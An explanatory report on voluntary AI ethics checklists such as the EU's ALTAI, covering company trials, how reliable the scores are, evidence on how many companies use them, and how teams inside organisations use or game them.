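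Borg and colleagues asked for three changes to the list. They wanted separate versions for different stages of a product's life, because the right answers change as the product does. The first version of SMIRK learned only from simulated images and raised no privacy concerns, but a later version would collect camera images from real streets and upload them every night. They also wanted versions for particular industries, and a clearer structure with less repetition and a number for every question.

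A larger trial took place in the Human Brain Project, a ten-year EU research programme with more than 500 people working on neuroscience and computing. An ethics review in January 2021 required the project to explain how its AI met the criteria for trustworthiness, so the exercise was not purely voluntary. The project's ethics team turned ALTAI into an online survey, changed some wording, and sent it out that autumn. They later analysed 115 replies.

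Only 14 of the 115 respondents reached the main questions. Seventy-five said they did not work with AI, and another 26 said their AI was not "significant", meaning that it was not designed to interact with people in a way that might affect them or society. Each researcher decided alone whether their AI was significant, so anyone who wrongly said it was not skipped the rest of the survey.

The 14 respondents knew about many of the usual concerns but often didn't connect them to their own work. Ten said their system could not affect human agency or autonomy. Four said their training data might be biased or lack diversity, and one respondent said the biases were geographical and therefore raised no issue of discrimination. Another saw no ethical concerns because the team was simply training a neural network. Several said any problems would depend on how others later applied the research.

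The last point is partly fair, since nobody can foresee every use of basic research. But a colleague from another discipline might have asked why a model trained on patients from a few regions would work equally well elsewhere. Nobody had that chance in the survey, because people filled it in alone rather than in the mixed teams that the expert group recommends. This made the survey a poor test of ALTAI as designed, but it may be a realistic picture of how a large organisation would use the list, since sending round a form is much easier than arranging dozens of meetings.

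The ethics team wanted someone to collect experiences and examples of good practice so that later users could see how others had dealt with a problem. It also wanted more guidance on how likely a harm must be before a researcher has to act on it. The team argued that the list should be one step in a wider process that includes ways to fix the problems identified with it.

### What the scores can and cannot support

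Radclyffe and colleagues reviewed ALTAI in 2023 by analysing the tool, without running a trial. They praised it for its breadth, for moving the debate from principles to procedures, and for being able to turn a review of governance into a number.

Their main criticisms were that the score ignores differences between companies and the risks of what they build. The tool applies the same standard to a start-up and a multinational, and to a company experimenting with AI and one whose whole business depends on it. It also scores software that allocates seats on a plane in the same way as software that helps to fly it. They wanted the tool to include risk and the rights assessment in its scores, and to let companies compare themselves with similar firms, as credit ratings and car safety ratings do. They also saw a case for independent assessors, because they thought companies should not grade themselves.

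The Norwegian results cast serious doubt on comparisons between firms. If one assessor can give a product 0 for transparency and another 4, a difference between two companies' scores may reflect only who filled in the form.

The four transparency scores have a variance, a standard measure of spread, of 3. If the true scores of different products had a variance of only 1, real differences between products would account for 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, of the variation between companies' scores. If each company averaged the scores of four independent assessors, that share would rise to 1/(1 + 3/4), or about 57%. These percentages are only an illustration, because the variance of 1 is invented and the 3 comes from a single product. Averaging also helps only if the assessors' errors tend to cancel out, which they won't if all the assessors lack the same documents.

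Small differences between scores deserve even less trust. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) reports that its software's lowest ALTAI scores were 3.66 for human agency and 3.75 for societal well-being. The team responded to the first by adding a disclaimer about respect for human autonomy, and decided that the five requirements with higher scores needed no further changes. A team can reasonably start looking for problems where its scores are low, but a high score is a poor reason to stop looking, because a team that has overlooked a fault will also rate itself highly.

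The list is more useful as a meeting agenda. It covers subjects that a technical team might forget, such as accessibility and the effect on people's jobs, and it gives lawyers and engineers the same questions to discuss. Tokas and colleagues think it works best for a system that a company built itself or knows in detail, that has a clear boundary, and that could do enough harm to justify questions about safety and human control. A recommender system that a shop bought from a supplier meets none of these conditions well.

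Even there, the questions nobody could answer were informative. The Norwegian company could have sent them to its supplier, starting with whether anyone had tested the recommender for bias, and made the answers a condition of renewing the contract. Tokas and colleagues want the tool to let assessors record their assumptions and how confident they are in each answer. A manager who read "0, because we have never seen a test" would know to ask for one.

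## How many companies use such tools, and which ones

The Norwegian marketplace completed ALTAI as part of a research project, and most other publicly recorded uses also come from research. Nobody seems to have published a count of the companies that use ALTAI on their own initiative, so the best evidence on uptake is indirect. The largest dataset covers almost 3,000 big companies, of which 13% publicly name an AI governance framework they follow and 28% report some kind of impact assessment for AI. Interviews with people who build AI systems suggest that responsible AI tools have become much more common since about 2023, but researchers mostly interview people at companies likely to have such tools.

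### Why nobody knows how many companies use ALTAI

ALTAI is voluntary and the results on its website are private, so outsiders learn about an assessment only if the company or a researcher mentions it.

University College Cork, which hosts the ALTAI website, should be able to count accounts, because users have to register before they can start, according to AI4Europe's *ALTAI assessment tool*. It offers the tool worldwide but doesn't appear to have published the number of accounts or completed assessments. The nearest figure is that more than 80 people from small firms and public bodies attended a training course that included hands-on use of ALTAI, according to University College Cork's *ENTIRE, UCC's School of Computer Science host first AI training course* (2024). It is unknown how many of them later assessed a real system at work.

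Even a published number of accounts would be hard to interpret, because a student or a curious lawyer can register and a company can use the printed list without an account. The number would also leave out companies that have copied parts of ALTAI into their own forms. *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an OECD entry in a catalogue of AI tools, allows for this.

Radclyffe and colleagues hoped their 2023 review would promote "more widespread adoption" of such a tool in industry. They evidently thought uptake was still too low more than two years after the list came out.

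### Five companies in 2019

*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019), one of the earliest studies of what companies did about AI ethics, interviewed six people at five companies that develop AI. Two of the companies had fewer than 25 employees, and the largest, a consultancy, had more than 100,000. None used a tool or method designed for taking ethics into account in AI development. All six interviewees agreed that considering ethics was useful for their organisation, but said their AI development practices did not do so.

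The companies nevertheless did some of what an ethics checklist covers. Four had taken steps to record who decided what during development. A healthcare software firm had removed functions from its system to make it more predictable. The chief technology officer of another small firm told the researchers, "I actually try to use the word 'ethics' as little as possible", because everyone understood it differently and might decide it had nothing to do with their work. A survey limited to "ethics tools" would probably miss much of what such a firm does.

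Five companies are also far too few to estimate a percentage. Even if 45% of all companies had been using ethics tools, a random sample of five would have included no users about one time in twenty (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). The final version of ALTAI did not exist yet either. The study suggests that these tools were not yet a normal part of AI development in 2019.

### What large companies disclose

The AI Company Data Initiative, a project of the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, has collected far more data. Their report, *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), presents the first results, which cover 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The project included more companies from sectors where AI posed greater risks to workers and human rights, and chose companies within each sector mainly by market value and number of employees. It aimed to draw about 60% of companies from developed markets and 40% from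 emerging ones, and added some that investors had nominated. The results therefore describe large companies and provide little information about start-ups.

A language model filled in a standard questionnaire for each company using the company's public documents, such as annual reports, policies and web pages on responsible AI. It was instructed to record a practice only where the text stated it explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

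The next table gives the main results. Apart from the 836, the numbers of companies are calculated from the percentages.

| What the company discloses | Share | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% | About 1,300 |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% | About 1,190 |
| Any impact assessment for AI | 28% | 836 |
| A data protection impact assessment | 18% | About 535 |
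| Alignment with an AI governance framework | 13% | About 390 |
| A policy that a person oversees AI systems | 12.4% | About 370 |
| A formal register of its AI models | 2.7% | About 80 |

The last row matters for checklists because a company can't assess all of its AI systems unless it knows which ones it has.

The 28.7% given on one page as the share of companies that follow at least one framework is probably misplaced. It conflicts with the adjacent text, where nearly nine in ten companies follow none, and with the 13% in the table. The same 28.7% appears elsewhere as the share of the 836 assessing companies that also have a human-oversight policy. The 7% figure for human rights impact assessments is ambiguous, because the summary seems to treat it as a share of the companies that do any assessment (about 60 companies) and the main text as a share of all companies (about 210). The larger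 number is more plausible, since if the percentages were shares of the assessing companies, the different kinds of assessment together would not account for most of the 836.

Companies that name a framework are also not necessarily using a voluntary checklist. Of those that name one, 53% cite the EU's AI Act, which is a law. Only 12% cite NIST's voluntary framework, or roughly 46 companies (1.6% of the whole sample). The project's standard answers do not include ALTAI, so a company that named it would presumably be counted under "other", along with every in-house framework. The 28% figure for impact assessments has a similar problem, because it includes some data protection assessments that the GDPR required anyway.

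The 13% is a fair estimate of how many large companies publicly claim to follow a framework, but the share that actually follows one could be higher or lower. An insurer might put every model through an internal checklist and never mention it in its annual report. A company can also easily write that it "aligns with" a framework, and the project did not inspect any completed assessments.

The differences between companies are probably more reliable than the overall level, because they were all measured the same way. In communication services, which includes media and telecoms, 34.4% of companies name a framework. The share is 26.6% in information technology, 24.1% in finance, 9.7% among industrial companies and 2.9% in energy. Companies worth at least $50 billion are nearly twice as likely to have an AI strategy as those worth less than $2 billion, and 16.4% of them report independent AI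 ethics resources, compared with 6% of the smallest. Some of this gap may exist because very large companies publish more documents for the language model to search.

### What practitioners tell researchers

The evidence from interviews is more encouraging. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computing and other fields, and then followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed research with evidence gathered directly from people working in industry, and read all of it without using generative AI.

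Deng and colleagues conclude that companies have steadily adopted more responsible AI policies, processes and tools, and that the change is clearest in studies from 2023 onwards. In earlier studies, researchers often had to introduce the tools themselves, and many participants had never heard of them. In later studies, many participants already used such tools and had adapted them to their own work. Early studies also found that practitioners rarely used fairness checklists day to day, but by 2024 Madaio and colleagues had observed data scientists and product managers rewriting checklist items to fit their existing workflows. Deng and colleagues cite 2024 research on organisations that had turned voluntary guidelines into mandatory internal checklists.

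Deng and colleagues do not estimate the share of companies that use any of these tools, and they could not do so from their material. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies, with an average of 27 participants. Only 28 studies used surveys, and two ran controlled experiments. Interview studies can show in detail how a team uses a checklist, but their participants are not a random sample of companies, even when many studies are combined.

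The participants were also mostly Western. Only nine papers included anyone from Asia. The review reports American participants in 130 papers in one place but about 38% in another, so their exact share is unclear. Most of the studies dealt with older kinds of machine learning, and Deng and colleagues don't know whether the findings apply to generative AI.

The reviewers also had close ties to their subject. Five of the nine work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written papers of the kind they were reviewing. Microsoft developed Fairlearn, one of the fairness toolkits that the review describes as little known at first and adopted later. These ties are a reason for some caution about the good news, but the review also includes unfavorable findings. More than 120 of the papers reported that companies gave responsible AI work a low priority, which Deng and colleagues treat as perhaps the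 biggest problem in the field.

The rise may reflect a change in whom researchers interviewed rather than a change in companies. Some of the recent evidence comes from practitioners who specialise in AI fairness, and few companies had such jobs in 2019. If researchers now interview more specialists, they will hear about more tools even if the average engineer's work hasn't changed. In one study in the review, Vaast largely avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They had noticed a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. That makes a real change in companies more likely, although it concerns attitudes and not the use of any particular tool.

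### How volunteers inflate the figures

Some of this research shows a clear selection effect, in which people who volunteer for a study differ from those who don't. For *Trustworthy AI in practice*, Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024) recruited 34 AI practitioners through their own contacts and those contacts' networks. They looked for people who had at least basic knowledge of trustworthy AI or had dealt with it at work, which made sense because they wanted to know what such people needed. But using this sample to estimate how many practitioners know about trustworthy AI would give an answer close to 100%.

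Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies, or 20%, use an ethics checklist, and a researcher sends all 1,000 a survey about responsible AI. Half of the companies that use one reply, because they are proud of their work or interested in the subject, but only a tenth of the others do. Checklist users would then make up 100 of the 180 respondents, or 56%, instead of 20%.

- Users who reply: 200 × 0.5 = 100
- Non-users who reply: 800 × 0.1 = 80
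- Apparent uptake: 100 / 180 ≈ 56%

The survey's estimate is nearly three times the true figure, even though every company answered honestly. A bigger survey would not correct this. If the researcher surveyed 10,000 companies, 1,000 users and 800 non-users would reply, so users would still make up 56% of replies.

The error depends on how much more likely users are to reply than non-users, which researchers seldom know. In the example, users were five times as likely. If they were only twice as likely, the same result of 56% would mean a true uptake of about 38%, and if they were ten times as likely, about 11%.

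The effect can also create a false trend. Suppose only 30% of the users had replied to an earlier survey, because the subject was less fashionable, and everything else was the same. That survey would have shown uptake of 60 / 140, or about 43%. A reader comparing the two surveys would see a rise of 13 percentage points, even though no company had changed what it did.

*Piloting a Maturity Model for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Ferreira, Grilo and Maia, 2025) reports a trial in Portugal of a self-assessment with 57 questions. The researchers based it partly on ALTAI, the EU's list, which they thought was too long for busy companies. Nineteen people at three companies and two research centres completed the self-assessment, most of them in 30 to 40 minutes. All five organisations said they would be willing to repeat it after one to three years and that they intended to act on some of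 the recommendations.

Those five came from a list of ten. Others on the list, including large companies and public bodies, had shown less interest because they had little experience of developing AI. If none of the other five organisations would have taken part, only half of the ten were willing to use the tool. The researchers also briefed the participants by video, calculated the scores and held a 90-minute meeting at each organisation to discuss them, so a company that repeated the exercise alone would have more to do.

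Ferreira and colleagues report that the five organisations reached the second of four levels on 44% of requirements, meaning that they mostly reacted to outside pressure. They reached the third, "proactive" level on another 33%. The paper's phrase "aware of requirements (44%)" therefore refers to a share of requirements, not of companies.

Of the three companies, a translation business built entirely on AI did best, reaching the top level on 7 of 20 items. An IT supplier to the financial sector did worst. It was the largest, with 650 employees, but had only just begun its first AI projects. In this tiny sample, dependence on AI seems to have mattered more than size, which fits the low figures for energy companies in the much larger dataset.

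### Pledges and testing pilots

Governments publish participation figures for some voluntary schemes, but these figures don't measure checklist use. The EU's AI Pact invites companies to prepare for the AI Act before its duties apply to them. The first group of just over a hundred companies signed in September 2024, according to the European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024), and the total has since passed 230.

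Signatories promise to adopt an AI governance strategy, to identify which of their systems the Act is likely to class as high-risk, and to improve their staff's understanding of AI. More than half have made further pledges, for example on human oversight. The European Commission mentions self-assessment of AI systems as one way to prepare, but a company can keep all three core promises without filling in an ethics checklist. The pledges are not legally binding, so signing shows only that a company intends to keep them. The Commission invited signatories to report publicly on their progress after a year.

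The signatories include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, SAP and IBM, as well as banks, insurers and telecoms companies. Meta, Apple and Anthropic are not on the list. Consultancies and sellers of AI governance software, such as 2021.AI, are well represented, and they may find customers among the companies that need to comply. The total of 230 signatories is small for a market the size of the EU. Even if only 10,000 companies there used AI, which is almost certainly far too low, the signatories would be 2.3% of them.

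Singapore's recent figures are for testing rather than self-assessment. Its Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the regulator IMDA. The AI Verify Foundation, which ran the pilot with IMDA, says more than 100 people were involved. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) records that a permanent successor opened in July 2025. These companies let outside specialists examine their products, which is more demanding than answering questions about themselves. The pilot wasn't designed to measure how many firms use Singapore's self-assessment guide, and its 17 volunteers provide very little evidence of that number.

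### Why use can rise while disclosure stays low

The interviews and the company disclosures cover different companies, which may explain why they seem to conflict. About 43% of the companies in the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO data are in Asia, but only nine of the 161 studies in the review had any Asian participants. The dataset also includes many utilities, property companies and mining or chemical firms, while the interviews were mostly with people who develop AI. Tools could easily have become common in software companies while remaining almost unknown in most of the energy sector.

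Interviews and studies of public documents also measure use differently. An interviewer counts a data scientist who runs a fairness toolkit on one product, but her employer may have no company-wide policy and nothing to put in its annual report. If, for example, 30% of large companies had at least one team using a responsible AI tool and 40% of those companies disclosed it, only 12% of large companies would appear in a study of public documents. A researcher who interviewed only people from the active teams would find tools in use at every company in the sample.

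Companies may also keep quiet because they fear admitting to a known risk, as Kleczewski and Strowel predicted during the EU pilot. A general statement about AI strategy carries less of that danger, which may help explain why strategies are much more common in public documents than impact assessments.

Use has probably grown since 2019, especially in large companies and those whose business depends on AI. Most companies with AI systems probably still don't assess them with an ethics checklist, but nobody has the data to estimate the percentage reliably. A national statistics office could collect that data by adding a question to a compulsory business survey, such as whether anyone had completed a written ethics assessment of an AI system in the past year. If the true share were 20%, a random sample of 1,000 companies would usually give an estimate within about 2.5 percentage points of it.

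## What happens to a checklist inside a company

Employees usually fill in a checklist on top of their other work and with a release date approaching. Interviews with practitioners suggest that they often have little time for the questions, and that their answers often don't reach anyone who can delay the product. Some companies have responded by hiring specialists and making a review part of every release, but researchers have mostly described these arrangements without measuring how well they work.

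Two studies of the same checklist come closest to showing what happens to one inside a company. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, who worked on 37 products, services or consulting projects. The researchers interviewed 14 people and ran 27 workshops, where product managers, engineers and designers marked the items their teams would find easy or difficult. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to adapt the finished checklist to their own projects while thinking aloud.

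Most of the researchers in both studies worked at Microsoft and were studying their own checklist. The 2020 team had not yet tried it on a real project, and only four of the 13 people in the 2024 study had used an AI ethics checklist before. Much of this evidence therefore describes what practitioners expected to happen, although they knew their own companies well.

### Who gets the job

In 2019, responsible AI work often fell to employees who volunteered for it. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews from late that year with 26 people at 19 organisations, all of whom already did some responsible AI work. Eleven did it outside their official job, and 14 worked alone. One interviewee said that volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance reviews. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers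 had investigated possible bias in models being prepared for release.

A checklist can move the job from a volunteer to someone with a formal duty. Most participants in the 2024 study expected a product, project or programme manager to take charge of the checklist, because these managers already handled legal and compliance forms. This makes some sense, since a manager can assign tasks and knows the schedule. But she usually has to ask the data scientists which items apply, and her success may depend on releasing the product on time. One participant in the 2020 study said that the way companies reward such managers encourages them to appear to have done the right thing.

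Even with a manager in charge, part of the work may be nobody's job. A consultant in the 2024 study said that writing the company's own version of the checklist was a "gray zone", and that the template didn't improve because nobody was responsible for it.

The problem extends well beyond product teams. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in Ireland and the UK whose jobs ranged from cybersecurity and data analysis to marketing and customer support. None was a machine-learning engineer. The researchers found them through their own professional networks. The next table shows how many interviewees raised each point.

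| What interviewees reported | Number out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Companies rushing to adopt AI without properly considering the risks | 13 |
| Departments that work in isolation and communicate poorly | 10 |
| A need for clearer lines of responsibility | 10 |
| Having to trust a third party's compliance blindly | 10 |
| No systematic testing for bias | 6 |
| Too little time or money to test for bias and reduce it | 6 |
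| An AI council or steering committee | 3 |

Some interviewees said that departments did not want responsibility for AI compliance and thought another department should handle it, especially the paperwork. Security and data staff talked about weaknesses in the systems, while marketing and business development staff tended to see accountability as the responsibility of the supplier or the compliance team. A company that sends a checklist to only one of these groups will probably get an incomplete set of answers.

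A checklist is harder to complete when the company bought the system from a supplier. The Norwegian marketplace could not answer many of ALTAI's questions about the recommender it had bought, and McCormack and colleagues heard that even a site visit could not fully establish whether a supplier's controls were sound. A customer may therefore copy the supplier's assurance into its own form, and anyone who later reads "yes, tested for bias" may not realise that nobody at the company has seen the test.

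To deal with unclear responsibility, some companies have set up committees with members from several departments, and others have hired specialists. Deng and colleagues found that research since 2023 describes dedicated posts such as responsible AI engineers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. A specialist is more likely than a volunteer working in her spare time to keep the checklist up to date and know whom to ask.

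### When the questions arrive

ALTAI groups its questions by ethical requirement, but product teams work in stages. Madaio and colleagues therefore divided their list into six stages, from first imagining a system to monitoring it after release. Participants wanted to answer the questions at moments when their work already stopped for another reason. The researchers call these "pause points", a term from research on surgical checklists.

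When a team uses a checklist affects what it can do with the answers. Suppose a company finds out a week before release that it trained its hiring software mostly on the records of successful men. It can add a warning to the manual or delay the release. If it had found out six months earlier, it could have collected better data at little extra cost. One practitioner in the 2024 study said his team discussed its ethics checklist at the start of a project, in a half-day kickoff meeting or a separate meeting.

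Most teams have less time than that. "I get paid to go fast," a software engineer told the 2020 researchers, and added that competitors released something new every week. According to Deng and colleagues, practitioners often had to fit their checks into schedules and budgets that product teams had set, so they evaluated systems for bias only superficially. More than 120 of the 161 papers Deng and colleagues reviewed mentioned the low priority of such work, so the problem is widespread.

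Start-ups struggle more with checklists than large firms do. Their staff often recognise that testing for bias matters, but they are trying to keep the business alive and have no dedicated team to do it. A founder can act on a worrying answer the same day, but may never find time to answer the questions. Start-up employees in the 2020 study said they had no formal process for any part of software development, so there was no existing review to attach a checklist to.

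One of the 2020 participants explained that when time is short, teams drop whatever is not an official process. This is a good reason to add fairness questions to a review that already exists. A policy specialist in the 2024 study preferred to do this with as little visible change as possible, because colleagues suffered from "review fatigue". The risk is that fairness then becomes a minor part of a privacy review. A privacy reviewer might approve hiring software because it never stores an applicant's age, and miss that it rejects older people based on their graduation year.

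The last stage, monitoring after release, seems to be the weakest. Participants in the 2020 study said their teams tracked revenue, speed and number of users once a product was in use, but typically had no process for tracking fairness, even if they had tested for it beforehand. Consultants could no longer see how a system behaved after they handed it to a customer.

### Turning a question into a task

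A team can find a checklist question interesting and still not know what to do about it. One participant in the 2024 study loved an item about who would gain or lose power because of a system, but predicted that colleagues would reply, "Well, what do I do about that?" Someone has to turn the item into a task, assign it and set a deadline. For a recruitment tool, the task might be to interview ten rejected applicants by the end of March. Participants thought this work would take more effort than teams expected, and many did not know who had the authority to decide which items came first.

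Worked examples can help. An engineer in the 2020 study described a privacy form that came with one or two rows already filled in, which showed him what a good answer looked like. Madaio and colleagues point out that the World Health Organization's surgical checklist has only 19 items but comes with a larger packet of guidance.

Teams also want to change the list, and research on aviation gives a reason to let them. After several airline crashes in the 1980s, researchers studied how pilots used checklists. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Pilots skipped items or ran several together when they thought other checks already covered them, and so missed critical actions. The researchers recommended letting airlines customise the lists and using a fixed routine in which, for example, the co-pilot reads out each item and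 the pilot confirms it.

Letting teams adapt a checklist is risky because they can delete the item that would cause them the most trouble. Madaio and colleagues ask how far people can change such a resource before it no longer reflects its designers' intentions, but they don't have an answer. A company could at least require a team to record which items it removed and why.

Discussing what to change in a checklist may be as useful as the edited checklist. A data science manager in healthcare said that people on his projects would later ask whether the model used race or gender. The team could then remind them of an earlier conversation, when it agreed that it needed this information to measure whether the model affected groups differently. Several other participants thought the process would make colleagues more aware of possible harms. The researchers did not test this, or whether greater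 awareness changed anyone's code.

### Who reads the answers, and who can delay a release

Many participants in the 2024 study did not know who should decide whether a team had completed an item properly. Several wanted someone to approve the work, but most thought their organisations had nobody with enough expertise. A product manager said she needed a trained adviser to read the documents, point out what the team had missed and say whether the project should continue.

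It was just as unclear who had the authority to stop a project. Under the fairness checklist, teams that cannot reduce a harm during development should consider abandoning the system, and teams whose released system fails its fairness criteria should consider shutting it down. But the same product manager did not know who would make the final "go" or "no-go" decision after a fairness test, or whether that person would need any expertise in the subject.

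Without a formal route for concerns, whether anyone acts on one depends heavily on who raises it. Several people told Rakova and colleagues that their coworkers listened to them because they were senior. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team had seen ethical problems but found it hard to get her managers and that team to talk to each other, and more senior people made the decisions.

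Speaking up can also be uncomfortable or risky. One technical employee in the 2020 study felt like an "annoying squeaky wheel" because the process had no set point for raising objections. Others worried about their careers. At a panel discussion, senior staff told a room of junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about the consequences. One participant thought that was easy for a senior person to say.

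A checklist may make it easier to raise a concern, because a designer can say she has reached item 12 instead of having to explain why she is holding everyone up. When hospitals introduced surgical checklists, nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns and surgeons were more likely to listen, according to research that Madaio and colleagues cite.

A checklist answer can reach someone powerful and still not lead to action. A senior data analyst told McCormack and colleagues that in sectors such as finance and insurance, analysts give senior leaders several options for which information a model should use, and the leaders choose mainly on the basis of profit. Bias may therefore remain even after leaders have seen the analysis. Other interviewees had found bias but felt unable to act, because they expected resistance or because leaders had dismissed such concerns before.

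Priorities can differ at each level of a company, too. A consultant in the 2024 study said that his clients' executives worried about responsible AI, their middle managers wanted the best performance figures, and many of the younger data scientists wanted to top a leaderboard. This is one man's impression, but it would explain how a company could sincerely announce a fairness policy that its managers then treat as a distraction.

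A check can gain the power to stop a release, as happened with accessibility (making products usable by people with disabilities). A participant in the 2020 study said that teams at first would not delay a product over accessibility problems but "now they definitely block shipping", even if only one person had asked for the review. Fairness is probably harder to enforce this way, because reasonable people can disagree about whether a credit model is fair, while a tester can see whether screen-reading software recognises a button. Such changes can also be slow. Another participant recalled that her company took years to start routinely writing software that worked in other languages.

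Practitioners have asked for similar powers over AI. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said that, ideally, companies would require a responsible AI review before releasing new features. At a workshop the researchers held at a machine-learning conference, several of the 13 small groups wanted employees, oversight committees and board members to be able to veto a system, with nobody able to overrule them. That would be a strong protection, but it would also let one mistaken reviewer block a useful medical product indefinitely. A more modest rule would let a named executive overrule the reviewer, but only with written reasons.

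### How a sincere team ends up ticking boxes

Even a well-meaning team can tick boxes without doing the thinking they were meant to prompt. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, studied how this happens with fairness toolkits, software packages that calculate measures of bias and offer ways to reduce it. These toolkits aren't checklists, but a team can use their results to tick a checklist item such as "Assess fairness criteria".

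The researchers asked 30 machine-learning practitioners to work through a realistic scenario, explaining aloud how they would build software to predict which hospital patients would return within 30 days. Twenty already had experience with one of two popular toolkits. The other ten did the task without a toolkit, then had a tutorial and did a similar task with one.

Before the tutorial, the ten beginners did not naturally think about whether the model's results were fair. Afterwards they discussed unfair results, compared measures and considered remedies. The toolkits had no noticeable effect on whether people thought about other questions of harm, such as whether the hospital should use such a model at all.

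Many participants also trusted the toolkits too much. They calculated every available measure without considering what it meant, or declared a model acceptable once some arbitrarily chosen figures looked good. Six of the 10 beginners did this, as did four of the nine people with more experience and two of the 11 with the most. The trend is plausible, but the groups are small. Even if experience made no difference, a gap as wide as the one between the beginners and the most experienced group would appear by chance about one time in 12.

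An example shows why choosing a measure arbitrarily is dangerous. Suppose the hospital's model selects patients for a follow-up call. Without the call, 20 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women will return within a month. The model selects 20 men and 20 women, all of whom need the call.

- Share of each group selected: 20% of men and 20% of women
- Share of those needing a call who get one: 20 / 20 = 100% of men and 20 / 40 = 50% of women

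The first measure shows perfect equality, but the second shows that half of the women who need help don't get it. A team that looked only at the first could honestly report that it had tested for bias and found none. *AI Fairness Checklist*, the published version of the list by Madaio, Stark and colleagues, notes that checking each group separately can also miss a problem, because people belong to several groups at once. A model might work well on average for women and for older patients but badly for older women.

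Talking to other people seemed to make participants more critical. Ten of them had learned about fairness by working with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines, and all ten chose measures to suit the case. Seven of the ten beginners looked at all the measures without asking what they meant. One beginner said that the interviewer's questions had changed his view more than the toolkit had. This makes the before-and-after comparison harder to interpret, because the beginners had a tutorial and a long conversation as well as the software.

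The wording of a checklist can't fully prevent teams from gaming it. Participants in the 2020 study feared that teams would game any item with a numerical target, so Madaio and colleagues left out thresholds and used open instructions such as "scrutinize". But a team can still claim to have scrutinised a dataset after a five-minute chat. Open instructions are harder to game than numerical targets and better at starting a discussion, though they are also harder to verify, because it is difficult to prove that no discussion took place.

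Dividing the work among departments adds to the problem. For example, a product manager might copy the system description from the previous project, an engineer might run a toolkit and attach the results, and a lawyer might confirm that the form is complete. If the engineer assumes that somebody else chose the right measure, and the lawyer assumes that the engineer did, all three can do their jobs honestly without anyone considering whether the product could hurt people.

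Financial incentives can make this carelessness worse. Interviewees told McCormack and colleagues that bonuses often depended on company goals such as getting systems certified, which rewarded staff for doing the minimum or even lying. They also said that existing checks focused more on keeping documents than on their quality. These comments were about compliance in general, including an information security standard, not voluntary AI checklists. If nothing depends on the result of a voluntary checklist, people have less reason to lie, but they may also not bother to complete it.

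### What seems to help

More recent studies are less pessimistic. Deng and colleagues found that fairness testing has become routine for some developers, especially where employers help them learn to use the tools. They also cite research from 2024 and 2025 in which leading firms had built responsible AI criteria into product development and required products to meet set risk thresholds before release. Teams at these firms have a practical reason to finish their assessments on time, because they can't release the product without them.

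Some practitioners' performance reviews now also cover how well they document the ongoing evaluation of their models. In 2019, the volunteers struggled to get any credit for such work. A manager in the 2020 study had already suggested that a vice-president see a quarterly list rating each product manager green, yellow or red on fairness, and ask how to help those in the red.

Whether such a scheme works depends on what the company rewards. A manager whose bonus depends on a green rating has a reason not to look too hard for problems, as with the bonuses for certification. If the vice-president responds to a red rating with more staff or a later deadline, the manager has a reason to report problems early. A company could also have someone from another team check a few assessments in detail each quarter, which would make careless answers riskier without adding much work for everyone else.

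These better practices may be concentrated in a minority of firms. Six of the 15 people in the Irish and British interviews still reported no systematic testing for bias, and those who had seen any said it usually depended on one person's interest. All 15 worked at organisations that already used AI in their main business. Large technology companies may have professionalised this work while many of the companies that buy and use AI have not.

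No study has compared similar companies with and without a dedicated role, a performance target or a release check, so it is hard to say which helps most. A release check is perhaps the most promising because it can stop a launch, whereas a busy team can ignore a specialist's advice. Competent people still have to run the check, and Deng and colleagues found that responsible AI teams were often severely understaffed, with insecure jobs and a high risk of burnout. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed in late 2019 had left their organisations by October 2020.

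## Whether checklists changed decisions and products

Researchers know much more about whether people can use responsible AI tools than about whether the tools change anything. Case studies report that ethical assessments led people to talk more about ethics, write more down, and occasionally change a design. A randomised experiment found no effect from reading a code of ethics, but reading a code is quite different from completing a checklist with colleagues.

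### What researchers have measured

In late 2022, Berman and colleagues searched for published evaluations of responsible AI tools. They began with 243 tools and removed 98, mostly for being too abstract, too narrowly technical or not really tools. From the remaining 145 they chose 27 that varied in type, purpose and maker, and read 37 publications about them. Most of the evaluations tested usability, and only four of the 37 publications discussed effectiveness directly.

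Only two of those four papers examined the "initial effectiveness" of workshop guides, one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops. The third asserted that its guide was effective and therefore had an impact on society. The fourth only noted that measures of ease of use miss part of what makes a project succeed.

In many of the evaluations, one person tested a tool alone on a public dataset, such as old census or credit records. The researchers had often recruited that person through their own contacts or at their own company. Such a test can show whether a data scientist understands a chart, but not whether her manager would give her time to fix the problem it reveals.

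Berman and colleagues also point out that ease of use and effectiveness can conflict. Many tools are meant to interrupt a team's usual way of working, yet evaluators tend to favour tools that fit into it smoothly. For example, a form with "no significant risk" already filled in would be easy to use but would not prompt a team to assess risk.

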